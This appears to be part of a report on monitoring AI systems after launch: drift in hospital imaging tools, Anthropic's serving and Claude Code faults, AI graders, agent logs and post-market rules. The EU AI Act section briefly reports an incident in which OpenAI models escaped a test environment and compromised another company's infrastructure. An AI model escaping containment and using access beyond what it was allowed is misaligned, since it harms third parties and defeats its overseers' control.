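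Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from the usual complaints and opened an investigation only late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. The company's tests had missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and different faults on different platforms produced contradictory reports.

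Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers, where a routing fault can show up. It also added a check for unexpected characters. According to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company told customers on 12 September that it had found the causes, more than five weeks after the routing fault began.

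### Claude Code in spring 2026

A similar case the next year involved neither the model nor the servers that run it. Claude Code is an agent, meaning a system that carries out a task through a series of its own actions, such as reading files, changing code and running tests. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

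- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster. It told users about this, but most kept the new default, and it reversed the change on 7 April after complaints.
- On 26 March, a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour began clearing it at every turn. The agent became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
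- On 16 April, a new line in the system prompt told the model to keep its messages short. Together with other changes to the prompt, this made its code worse, and Anthropic removed the line four days later.

The bug in clearing old reasoning had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated display change hid it in most of the staff's own test sessions. Anthropic had tested the new prompt for weeks without seeing a decline, and only a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop. If that was a drop in success rate from 70% to 67%, detecting it reliably would take about 3,000 tasks per version, assuming each version got different tasks.

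Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the same version as the public, and it will test every change to the system prompt on each model. It says users found the problems and reported them. An outside test of the model's endpoint would not have detected them, because customers who called the model directly were unaffected.

### A routine for customers

Suppose the hospital rents a language model to record whether each radiologist's report describes disease, then checks its X-ray tool against the results. It should first ask for a pinned version, one with a fixed date or number, and store the version name with every answer. A pinned version protects the hospital from planned replacements, but not from faults like Anthropic's, which affected models whose names had not changed.

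The hospital then needs written requirements and a fixed set of prompts to test the model against them. Chishti and colleagues recommend grouping the prompts by risk and setting a separate pass mark for each group, so that a gain in one can't hide a loss in another. For a programming assistant, they suggest that more than 95% of database code should pass its tests, all structured output should have the right format, and no code should break security rules. The customer would adopt a new version only if it met these conditions.

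A pass mark of 100% is risky for a system whose output varies at random. If the model gets the format right 99% of the time, a test with 75 answers has a 53% chance of containing at least one failure, so the hospital would reject an unchanged model about half the time. A test of that size is about large enough to detect a fall from 99% to 95%. The answers should come from many prompts, because a model often repeats its mistakes when given the same prompt again.

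Running a prompt only a few times gives weak evidence of drift. In a small trial with 25 prompts and seven Claude models, Chishti and colleagues ran each prompt three to five times. One database function passed every test on one day and failed one test the next, which they take as a sign of an unannounced change to the provider's systems. But a model that fails a test 10% of the time will pass five runs in a row 59% of the time, so the failure could easily be chance.

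Fortune (2025) reports that a team at MIT put the same 12,000 questions about the US election to a dozen language models almost every day from July to November 2024 and collected more than 16 million answers. A hospital can manage with far fewer questions, but it should keep the wording, the settings and the time between runs the same.

The prompts also have to reach the model through the same interface that its users use. In January 2024, about 50 experts tested five models on voting questions through their developer interfaces and judged half of the answers inaccurate. The experts acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that these interfaces don't always give the same answers as the websites, so the error rate for voters on the websites may have been different.

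Even testing through the right route may not be enough, because answers about elections can also vary between users, according to Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections*. The researchers studying these answers say it is too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy.

A fixed set of prompts can't reveal problems with the kinds of questions it leaves out, so the hospital also needs people to check the model's answers on a sample of real reports each month.

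### When the AI grader changes

Many organisations save money by having a second language model grade the answers, but that grader can drift too. In the hospital's case, the rented model grades the X-ray tool. Suppose it correctly finds disease in the reports of 500 patients a month, of whom the tool flagged 450. After an unannounced update, it also counts as diseased 50 patients whose reports contain vague wording, such as "small shadow, probably an old scar". The tool flagged none of these patients. Its measured sensitivity therefore falls from 90% to 82% (450/550), the same fall the gateway fault caused, even though the tool has not changed.

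To detect this, the hospital can keep a fixed reference set of old reports with expert labels and have the grader label them again each month. The set has to include many borderline cases. Vague reports make up only 50 of the 10,000 a month, so a random sample of 300 would contain one or two of them, too few to reveal the problem.

The same method works for a chatbot. Suppose the grader approved 90% of the chatbot's answers in month 1 and approves 82% of this month's. If today's grader approves 84% of the stored answers from month 1, the change in the grader accounts for six points of the eight-point drop. Before replacing a grader, the hospital should have the old and new ones grade the same answers. Using the same model as both chatbot and grader is risky, because one update could make the answers worse and the grading more lenient.

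### Why agents need a record of every step

Monitoring an agent requires checking the steps it took as well as its final answer. Suppose the hospital has an agent that reads an X-ray report, finds the patient's record, looks for earlier scans and books a follow-up. Its final message, "Appointment booked", is the same whether or not it checked that it had the right patient. It may skip that check for months before it confuses two patients with the same name and someone notices.

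Small changes also add up over a long task. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent and never corrected, it completes 82% of its tasks without a mistake. At 98% per step, that falls to 67%. A test of single steps would need a lot of data to detect the one-point difference, but the difference in completed tasks is 15 points.

An agent can change even if nobody updates it. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that they rest on assumptions that hold less well for agents, such as that the system in use is still the one the testers examined. An agent that stores what it learns from earlier tasks will behave differently after a week of work. Test results can therefore go out of date, and the researchers recommend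 deciding in advance when they expire.

To monitor an agent, the hospital should log every action in order, along with the contents of the agent's memory. Each month, it can give the agent the same tasks in a test copy of the hospital's systems and compare the sequences of actions. Useful measures include the number of steps, how often the agent repeats an action, and whether it opens the patient's record before booking. Sequences may differ for good reasons, so the hospital should set rules for the steps that matter instead of requiring the same sequence each time. Running the tasks once with a saved copy of the original memory and once with the current memory helps show whether a change in behaviour comes from the model or the memory.

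The best measured evidence of a change in an agent's sequences of actions comes from Claude Code. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls (the agent's requests, such as to read a file or run a program). She found that the agent had shifted from researching the code first to editing it first, and that its reasoning had become measurably shallower. These symptoms closely match the faults Anthropic describes in its own account, though that account does not confirm every claim in the audit.

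The audit used existing sessions, not a fixed set of tasks, so part of the shift could have come from changes in the work people gave the agent. It also can't separate the effects of the lower default for reasoning from those of the bug that erased earlier reasoning, since the two overlapped for almost two weeks. Repeating fixed tasks would solve the first problem, but only if the tasks resemble real use closely enough. Short, uninterrupted tasks would never have triggered the bug, which appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour.

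## What to do when a monitor raises an alarm

After an alarm, the hospital first has to decide whether staff can keep using the tool while engineers look for the cause. As a simple precaution, radiologists using the X-ray tool can ignore its flags and read the scans in order of arrival. They may have to do this for some time. Anthropic, for example, took more than five weeks to find the causes of its serving faults.

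### Finding the cause

Engineers can work through five questions, starting with the ones that are quickest to answer.

| Question | Record needed | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Is the monitor faulty? | The cases behind the alarm, and the monitor's own version history | Recalculate the figure by hand |
| Did a data feed break? | Lists of scans taken and received, missing values, sample images | Compare them with the baseline |
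| Did a version change? | Dated versions of the model, threshold, gateway and scanner software | Look for a change just before the decline, and rerun stored scans through the old version |
| Did the case mix or prevalence move? | Cohort fields, baseline images and scores | Compare the two periods, cohort by cohort |
| Did the relation between inputs and right answers change? | Recent labels for ordinary cases, and the diagnostic criteria in force | Measure accuracy on cases that look like baseline ones |

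The order matters because a fault missed early in the list distorts the later checks. If a gateway drops emergency scans, for example, prevalence can appear to have shifted.

The first step is to check the monitor, because the alarm may be false. For example, if radiologists adopt a new report template, the software that searches their reports may start to count "no sign of pneumonia" as a case of pneumonia. The measured sensitivity of a pneumonia-detection tool would then drop, although the tool had not changed. Someone who read 50 of the supposed misses would notice this within an hour or two. The alarm may also be due to chance, since a CUSUM chart with its alarm threshold set at 5 raises a false alarm about every eight months.

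For the third question, the Royal College of Radiologists tells departments to keep an inventory of their AI tools, with the current version of each and the year they installed it. A year is not precise enough to match to a decline that began in a particular week, so the hospital should record the exact date. The hospital also needs the same record for its scanners and its gateway.

Engineers should also check how much of the decline a suspected cause explains. In month 10, the tool again flagged 90 out of 100 diseased scans with the old gateway software, so the software explained the whole decline. If the tool had flagged only 70, the engineers would have had to keep looking for other causes.

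### A software upgrade on mammography machines

The Royal College of Radiologists uses the breast-screening tool mentioned earlier as a case study. Its recall rate, the share of women it would call back for further tests, jumped after an upgrade to the mammography machines. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) report this in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*. They ran the tool, a commercial product called Mia, on stored images from 55,916 screening visits in the Grampian region of Scotland, so it did not recall anyone.

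The guidance merges two findings when it says that the recall rate tripled to nearly 50%. With the vendor's standard threshold, the tool would have recalled 47.7% of the women over the three years. With the threshold that the vendor then set for this site, the monthly recall rate rose from 8–13% before the upgrade to 24–39% after it.

To find the cause, the researchers plotted the recall rate for each machine separately and saw that it jumped on different dates. The image headers, the technical data stored with each picture, showed that the jumps matched an upgrade of the machines' software from version 1.7 to 1.8. The AI model had stayed the same. A change in the women attending would not explain why the rates jumped at different times, and the first human reader's monthly recall rate stayed between about 3% and 8% throughout. The screening service happened to stagger the upgrade across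 its machines. If it had upgraded them all on the same day, the human readers' figures would have been the main evidence against a change in the patients.

The vendor fixed the jump by setting separate thresholds for images from the old software (0.27) and the new (0.43). The guidance reports that the recall rate then met clinical expectations and that sensitivity stayed high, even for interval cancers, which appear between screenings. In the study, however, the tool would have recalled 13.0% of women, compared with 5.4% for the first reader. It would have caught 91% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 86% for the first reader, but only 34% of the interval cancers.

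### Telling covariate shift from prevalence shift

De Vries and colleagues could find the cause because the image headers recorded the upgrade. Without such a record, engineers have to infer the type of shift from the images and scores. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, propose a way to do this without labels:

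1. Test whether the model's outputs or the images themselves differ from a reference set. A general image model, trained without diagnoses, turns each image into a list of numbers for this purpose.
2. If they differ, estimate the new prevalence from the model's outputs.
3. Resample the reference set so that it has this prevalence.
4. Compare the images again. If the difference has gone, the cause is prevalence shift.
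5. If it remains, there is covariate shift. If adjusting the prevalence removed a difference in the outputs, there is prevalence shift as well.

Step 1 needs both tests because they detect different changes. On chest X-rays, the test on outputs found fewer than 5% of changes in the ratio of men to women, while tests on images found fewer than half of the prevalence shifts.

The researchers created shifts by resampling public collections of chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. With 500 new images, the method identified 85% of prevalence shifts. It identified 89% of shifts caused by different scanners or imaging sites, using 500 images or 250 mammography exams. Mixtures of both types were harder to identify. With 1,000 images, the method averaged 85%, but it scored below 80% on some of the datasets. The method also can't distinguish new patients from new equipment, and it can't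 identify concept drift, so the hospital still needs labels for the last question on the list.

In this paper, Roschewitz and colleagues also warn against mistaking covariate shift for prevalence shift, but they did not measure how much this mistake damages calibration. For example, suppose a scanner update raises the scores of healthy scans, so the X-ray tool flags 2,200 scans a month instead of 1,400, while 5% of scans still show disease. An engineer who assumes that sensitivity and specificity are unchanged will calculate that prevalence has risen to 15%, and will multiply the odds of disease by 3.35 for every scan. This correction raises a score of 0.30 to 0.59, even though the update had already made the scores too high.

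*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for correcting for scanner changes, developed partly at the company that makes Mia. The method matches scores from the new scanner to those from the old one by percentile. For example, it replaces a score at the 95th percentile on the new scanner with the 95th-percentile score on the old. In tests on mammograms and tissue slides, this largely restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity. For mammography, about 500 unlabelled cases from the new scanner were enough.

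This correction assumes that prevalence is about the same on both scanners. If a pneumonia outbreak had caused the 2,200 flags, the correction would cut them to about 1,400 even though 1,500 patients had the disease that month. The researchers say that nobody should use the method for automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unclear. They suggest waiting a few days between detection and correction so that a person can investigate.

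### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Finding | Usual remedy | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty monitor | Repair it and recalculate past months | The tool may have declined while the monitor was wrong |
| Broken data feed | Repair it and rerun the affected scans | Some scans may be lost |
| Harmful update | Roll back to the previous version | The old version may not suit the current equipment |
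| New equipment, but scores still rank patients well | Set a new threshold for that equipment | Prevalence may have changed too |
| Changed prevalence | Recalibrate the scores | Covariate shift can look the same |
| Changed relation, or worse ranking | Retrain and repeat the acceptance test | New labels may be few or wrong |
| Decline in one cohort | Restrict the tool to other cohorts | Staff may not know whom it leaves out |
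| Serious decline, cause unknown | Suspend the tool | Staff may struggle without it |

Recalibration changes the scores, while a new threshold changes only which scans the tool flags. Ordinary recalibration and a new threshold both keep the scores in the same order, so neither can restore both sensitivity and specificity if the tool has become worse at ranking patients.

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran a silent trial of Google's mammography system on 9,266 new cases at 12 London screening sites, with thresholds based on older data, mostly from 2016. After two weeks, the system's recall rates at the two screening services were 11.3% and 12.3%, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers wanted the system to stay within two percentage points of the first reader,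 so they raised the thresholds. In the following weeks, its recall rate was two points above the first reader's at one service (6.7%) but still more than five points above at the other (10%).

The system's AUROC was 0.98, the same as in the earlier data, which suggests that changing a threshold was the right response. Kelly and colleagues suspect several causes, including newer machines, human readers who had become more specific, and a different mix of cases. They expect that new thresholds can compensate for moderate drift but that large changes in imaging may require retraining. After two weeks they had only recall rates, which can't show how many cancers the system is missing.

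Deciding whether to roll back an update can be hard because it may be unclear which version is right. In the Royal College of Radiologists' second example, a hospital compared the old and updated versions of a tool that measures lung nodules on CT scans, using the same scans for both. The versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the difference in size was large enough to change the follow-up. The comparison showed that the update mattered, but not which version was right, so the hospital would need an expert to measure some of the nodules on which they disagreed before rolling back.

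### Setting limits before launch

A limit is easier to agree on before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to defend or blame the tool. It should depend on how serious an error would be and on what the hospital would do without the tool.

Suppose a false flag costs one point. A miss might cost 10 points if radiologists read every scan and it only delays the diagnosis, and 100 if nobody reads the unflagged scans. In the second case, switching the tool off means reading all 9,500 healthy scans, at a point each. (For simplicity, assume that radiologists find all the disease in the scans they read.)

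| Monthly cost in points | Radiologists read every scan | Nobody reads unflagged scans |
|---|---|---|
| Tool at 90% sensitivity | 1,450 | 5,950 |
| Tool at 82%, after the gateway fault | 1,850 | 9,950 |
| Tool switched off | 5,000 | 9,500 |
| Suspend if sensitivity is below | 19% | 83% |

The same gateway fault would therefore justify suspending the tool in the second case but not in the first, where even a poor tool speeds up more diagnoses than it delays. The result depends heavily on the weights. If the penalty for an undiagnosed patient were 200 points, the limit would be 91%, and the hospital should never have used the tool in this way. Doctors and patients should choose these weights, since they can't be derived from statistics.

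Suspending the tool can be more disruptive than it appears from the table. At a minute per scan, reading the 8,600 unflagged scans takes 143 hours a month, and patients will wait if the hospital doesn't have radiologists available. A hospital that relies on a tool this much needs a staffing plan for suspending it.

The limit for starting an investigation can be much tighter. Where radiologists read every scan, each percentage point of lost sensitivity counts as a loss of 50 points a month. If an investigation takes staff time worth 300 points and the next routine audit is three months away, a fall of two percentage points justifies the investigation, provided it leads to a repair.

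The hospital also has to decide what to do when the data are unclear. One month's estimate of sensitivity has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so a result of 85% doesn't rule out a true value below 83%. If nobody reads the unflagged scans, it is safer to suspend the tool as soon as the lower end of the confidence interval falls below the limit, even though some suspensions will be unnecessary.

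Someone must also have the authority to act. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends naming one person who is responsible for monitoring and reports regularly to the clinical director. It leaves the limits to local governance meetings and lists temporary suspension as one possible response. Hospitals could sensibly also let any radiologist on duty stop the tool, including at night, but require a new test and the named person's approval before anyone turns it back on. Otherwise, the people who see the harm may be unable to stop it, as in Austin, where the school district counted the violations but only Waymo could take its cars off the road.

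### One decision scheme: AEGIS

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) turns such limits into fixed rules for repeatedly retrained medical AI. The rules produce one of four decisions about each new version and, separately, an alarm about the version already in use. The table shows the main rules from the paper's example, a sepsis prediction model. The software checks the four decisions in order and stops at the first that applies.

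| Output | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity below 65% |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity below 66%, specificity below 60%, or sensitivity more than 1.5 points below that of the first approved version |
| Conditional approval, with closer monitoring | 30% to 70% of the monitored inputs have shifted, or there are concerns about fairness or explainability |
| Approve | None of the above |
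| Alarm about the current version | Sensitivity on new data below 65% or clearly lower than at approval, or more than 90% of inputs have shifted |

Keeping the alarm separate from the decision on a new version is useful because a hospital may or may not have a good replacement for a failing model. If the scheme rejects the new version and raises an alarm about the current one, the hospital has no version it can trust, and the obvious response is to suspend the model.

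Afdideh and colleagues tried the scheme on 11 successive versions of the sepsis model, using real patient records and some that they had deliberately corrupted. Each of the scheme's outputs occurred at least once, but the researchers had designed the data to produce them. They describe the thresholds as illustrative.

The trial shows why a hospital should test its rules as well as its model. The ninth version received approval with a sensitivity of 69.7%, 2.6 points below the first approved version's 72.3%. Because of that drop, the version should have gone to clinical review under the published rules. The rules also have a gap when 80% of the inputs have shifted. That is too many for conditional approval and too few for an alarm, so a new version could pass with no extra monitoring.

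### Why automatic retraining can make matters worse

Retraining after an alarm helped in the Toronto study of hospital records. But a system that retrains itself after every alarm does so without diagnosing the cause, and it may learn from the data that caused the alarm. In the last round of the sepsis trial, the researchers added 25,000 records with noisy inputs and many wrong labels. The retrained model's sensitivity fell from 82% to 43%, but its AUROC fell only from 0.919 to 0.912, so the model would have passed a check of AUROC alone.

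The scheme rejected that model, but the trial added new data to the training set regardless of the decision, so the next version would have learned from the same corrupted records. A hospital should quarantine suspicious data as well as reject the model trained on them.

Correct data can also harm a model if they differ from the cases that matter most. In a second trial, Afdideh and colleagues trained a model to outline brain tumours on scans taken after treatment, then gradually added 1,251 scans taken before surgery. They measured how well its outlines overlapped with experts' outlines, where 1 is a perfect match. On a fixed set of 200 patients scanned after treatment, the score rose from 0.726 to 0.742, then fell to 0.698 as they added the rest. These are small differences for a test on 200 patients. But the model scored about 0.9 on each new batch, so anyone who tested it only on the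 latest data would have thought it was doing very well.

Retraining can also use outcomes that the model's own predictions have altered, as in the intensive care simulation described earlier. For these reasons, a retrained model should pass a new acceptance test, on both a fixed reference set and recent cases, before it replaces the old one.

### Who does the monitoring

In hospitals, it is often unclear who is responsible for this work, a problem Owens and colleagues call a "responsibility vacuum". They interviewed 21 experts, of whom ten worked in clinical informatics, five in law or ethics, three in computer science and three as clinicians. All but two were in the United States. Nearly all knew that models degrade, but most of their institutions monitored models only ad hoc. An informatics chief at a large medical centre recalled that nobody there had monitored anything about five years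 earlier, and that the first improvement was an annual check. Another participant described a non-AI laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months until a researcher happened to notice.

When the interviewers asked who should do the monitoring, participants often named someone other than themselves. A machine-learning researcher said it wasn't a researcher's job and that hospital IT departments were too busy with old software. Several doubted that doctors had the time or expertise. One legal expert compared relying on the doctor to a football team that sends "everybody off the field except the goalie". Staff turnover also makes monitoring harder, because junior engineers learn how a system works and then leave for better-paid jobs.

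Owens and colleagues put much of the blame on incentives. Hospitals want to adopt AI quickly and fear being left behind, and they may avoid liability for harms they never discover. The researchers call this "strategic ignorance". The interviews show that people knew about drift and didn't monitor it, but they are weaker evidence of the reason, which could also be a lack of money or staff. The sample was small, and the researchers found participants partly through personal contacts. All the participants did some academic research, so hospitals without such staff may well monitor less. One participant suggested copying the rules for American hospital laboratories, each of which must appoint a director who is responsible for the quality of its tests.

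### How much evidence there is that monitoring works

Hospitals that do want to monitor their AI systems have little evidence to guide them. Of Naveed and colleagues' 78 sources, nine evaluate monitoring in live production, and only 24 others test it offline or under controlled conditions. The evidence is especially thin for generative AI, where much of it consists of vendors' claims.

The review also found that software now handles much of the monitoring and alerting, while people still do much of the investigation and repair. A test that counts only correct alarms doesn't measure investigation or repair. The useful measures for a hospital are how long a fault lasts before it is repaired and how many patients it affects in that time. In the gateway example, the tool failed to flag the scans of roughly 200 patients over five months. An alarm after a week would have prevented most of those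 misses, but only if someone had read it and known to check the gateway.

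## What regulators require after launch

In the hospitals that Owens and colleagues studied, monitoring depended largely on whether staff chose to do it. Regulators are starting to change that. Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that Britain, the EU and the US all spent 2026 moving more of their oversight of medical AI from approval to real-world use, and that this could benefit patients if someone enforces and pays for the monitoring. Some rules oblige a company to measure how its system performs, while others oblige it only to report harm it happens to learn about.

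### Monitoring duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets its strictest operating rules for high-risk systems, such as credit-scoring tools and most AI medical devices that need an outside body's approval. The X-ray tool's vendor is the "provider" under the Act, and the hospital is the "deployer".

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months is a short record for detecting drift. In month 14, a hospital that kept only six months of logs would still have results from just before the gateway fault, but none from the baseline period.

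Article 26 also requires the hospital, as the deployer, to monitor the tool according to the vendor's instructions. If the hospital has reason to think the tool endangers patients, it must stop using the tool and tell the vendor and the authorities. But if the instructions don't mention measuring sensitivity, the hospital can probably comply without measuring it.

The main duty to measure falls on the provider. Article 72 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, requires the provider to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" performance data throughout the system's lifetime. The provider must use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, including an appropriate level of accuracy, and must have a written monitoring plan. The effort should be proportionate to the risk, but the article doesn't specify a sample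 size, metric or alert threshold.

Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident to the national authority once the provider has established that the system caused the incident or probably did. The law firm Jones Walker (2025) gives deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted in draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), covers harm that a system causes "directly or indirectly". The word "indirectly" matters for a triage tool, because a missed flag harms a patient only by delaying a human reading.

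For medical devices, *Article 73* limits reports under the AI Act to breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If the X-ray tool contributes to a death, the vendor reports it under the EU's older law on medical devices, which has its own surveillance duties. A tool that consistently failed patients of one ethnic group might be reportable under the AI Act as well.

Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) discusses a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of another company's infrastructure. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office. Herbosch considers it reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

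### Which dates apply after the 2026 amendments

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the parts of the Act that contain Articles 12, 19 and 26, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, so they apply from the Act's general start date.

| Duty | Credit-scoring model | X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and monitoring by the deployer (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
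| Provider's monitoring and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) | 2 August 2026, on paper | 2 August 2026, on paper |

Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* takes the second row at face value and lists these duties as applicable since August for products such as medical devices. Under the text of the law, though, they probably have little effect yet. The rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed. The amended Article 111(2) also exempts a high-risk system that was on the market before its start date, unless its design changes significantly after that date. An X-ray tool that goes on sale in 2026 will be on the market before its start date of August 2028, so its vendor seems to have no duties under the Act for now, though an authority could read the text differently.

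The exemption also covers new units of an existing design. If a vendor sells one unit of the X-ray tool before August 2028, it can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting the new requirements. This favours models that nobody updates, although they can drift too. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030.

The Commission's template for monitoring plans does not exist yet, although the original Act required a binding one by 2 February 2026. The European Union has replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that companies can adapt their plans to their own organisations. That leaves providers of credit-scoring models three months to use the template before their other duties begin. Guidance on incident reports is also overdue. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026)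 reports that the final version had not appeared by late July, and that several member states had not yet appointed authorities to supervise certain systems.

Article 4a, an amendment already in force, affects the monitoring of small groups by allowing providers and deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A hospital that wants to check two years later whether the bias has returned should therefore keep the error counts for each group, provided that the counts no longer identify anyone.

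### What American device makers must report

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a manufacturer to report when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The manufacturer must also report a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again. The usual deadline is 30 days, or five working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and serious injuries to the manufacturer, but they don't have to report malfunctions.

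These rules work better for a device that stops working, such as a pump, than for a model whose performance declines. The X-ray tool missed 50 diseased scans a month when it worked as intended and 90 after the gateway fault. No single miss shows that the tool's performance has changed, so a manufacturer that doesn't measure sensitivity may never learn that it has something to report.

A manufacturer that wants to correct a decline may need the FDA's permission, because significant changes to a device normally require a new application. A predetermined change control plan makes repairs faster by letting the FDA authorise specified changes in advance, though the manufacturer still has to detect the decline. The plan describes each change, how the manufacturer will make and test it, and its benefits and risks. For example, the X-ray tool's vendor might get permission to set a new threshold for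 each new type of scanner, provided sensitivity on 500 labelled scans stays above 88%. It couldn't use the plan to turn a tool that orders a reading list into one that reports scans by itself, because that would be a new intended use.

In September 2025, the FDA requested public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real-world use. It asked which measures and data sources people relied on, what should trigger a closer assessment, and how users' behaviour affected results. The request created no new duties. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months include final guidance on managing AI devices over their lifecycle and a first draft of guidance on generative AI.

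### The ECRI contract

On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026), an American healthcare safety nonprofit, announced that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor the real-world performance of AI medical devices. The work appears to be at an early stage. Two weeks before the announcement, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said in a talk that ECRI was looking for hospitals to help it build a framework for evaluating devices (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). He gave no timetable, contract value or names of hospitals.

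ECRI already has a network through which hospitals report problems with medical devices. At the time of the talk, it had extended this network to AI and begun to receive reports, but its system for measuring performance across hospitals was still a plan.

Schabacker also questioned how much protection a human check provides. If a clinician only glances at an X-ray after the AI has read it, the hospital doesn't know how often such checks catch a serious error, so it needs to audit the check itself.

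### British rules for manufacturers and advice for hospitals

New rules on surveillance of medical devices after launch took effect in Great Britain on 16 June 2025. Manufacturers must have a surveillance plan, collect data throughout a device's lifetime and summarise the data in periodic reports. They must report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), usually within 15 days, but within ten for a death and two for a serious threat to public health. They must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could change the balance of benefit and risk. This duty comes closest to covering drift because it concerns the rate of incidents, but manufacturers can count only the incidents they know about.

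Hospitals have fewer legal duties. The Royal College of Radiologists sets out four steps in its guidance of March 2026:

1. List every AI device in the department. Since October 2024, the law has required such a list for software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, such as X-rays and CT scans. The college suggests including other AI devices too.
2. Decide what to monitor, under the headings of people, process and product. These cover whether staff use the tool as intended, whether it processes all the relevant images promptly, and whether its findings are accurate.
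3. Collect data, including audits against a reference standard and the vendor's figures for processing times and failures.
4. Act on problems, and report adverse incidents to the MHRA whether or not the vendor is involved.

The college counts an event that almost caused an injury as an adverse incident. It also encourages departments to share their audits and enter their tools in its national registry, so that hospitals with the same tool can find one another. If a software update lowers the tool's sensitivity at five hospitals, they could notice the drop much sooner together than alone.

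### Outcome analysis in banks

In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7, which called for banks to compare their models' predictions with actual results. This "outcomes analysis" includes back-testing a model's forecasts over a period that the developers had not used to build the model.

Because loan outcomes arrive late, the regulators asked for early-warning measures that start soon after launch, in addition to back-testing. They also expected a bank that bought a model to test it on the bank's own outcomes. A similar rule for hospitals would require them to test a model on their own patients' outcomes, whereas buyers of the first Epic Sepsis Model could rely on the vendor's marketing claims.

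Supervisory guidance for banks doesn't have the force of law, but examiners use it when they inspect a bank. In October 2025, the OCC told smaller banks that they don't have to validate every model every year, and said it was considering wider changes. Banks should therefore check which version of the guidance is current.

### NIST's survey of monitoring

NIST sets no binding rules for hospitals or banks, but its publication AI 800-4 (Rao et al., March 2026) shows why regulators find it hard to write precise ones. It draws on 87 papers and on workshops attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It sorts monitoring into six categories, and the table lists these and adds examples for the X-ray tool.

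| Category | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Sensitivity compared with the baseline |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Scans lost at the gateway |
| Human factors | Is it clear and useful to people? | Flags that radiologists reject |
| Security | Can it withstand attack and misuse? | Tampering with images |
| Compliance | Does it follow the rules? | Logs kept for the legal minimum |
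| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people flourish? | Unequal care across a region |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the excerpts from the papers, which may mean that researchers have neglected the subject.

The survey lists drift detection and the missing baselines mentioned earlier as unsolved problems. Participants said it was often unclear what to measure and what to do when a monitor finds an anomaly. Without agreed measures, a regulator can hardly set a common alarm threshold. Participants also asked how human labelling should work alongside AI graders as systems spread, and one complained that people ignore the uncertainty in their monitoring results. These views come from workshops, so they don't show how common each problem is.

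### Who measures and who sees the results

| Rules | Who must measure | What they must keep | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, once it applies | Provider, with data from deployers | Logs for six months, and the monitoring plan | Provider, and authorities after an incident or on request |
| US medical devices | Usually nobody, beyond investigating reported problems | Files on complaints and reportable events | FDA, and the public for many event reports |
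| British medical devices | Manufacturer | Surveillance plan and reports | MHRA, after an incident or on request |
| British hospitals | Hospital, as recommended practice | List of software, by law for X-rays and CT | Clinical director, and others if the hospital shares |
| US banks (2011 guidance) | Bank, including for models it buys | List of models and records of their tests | Senior managers and examiners |

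The European and British device rules make the manufacturer responsible for monitoring its product after launch. The manufacturer has the most data about the product and the most to lose from a bad result. The hospital has the diagnoses and can find a fault in its own gateway, but the law obliges it less to look. Under these rules, patients usually can't see a tool's current sensitivity.

### Whether incident reports are enough

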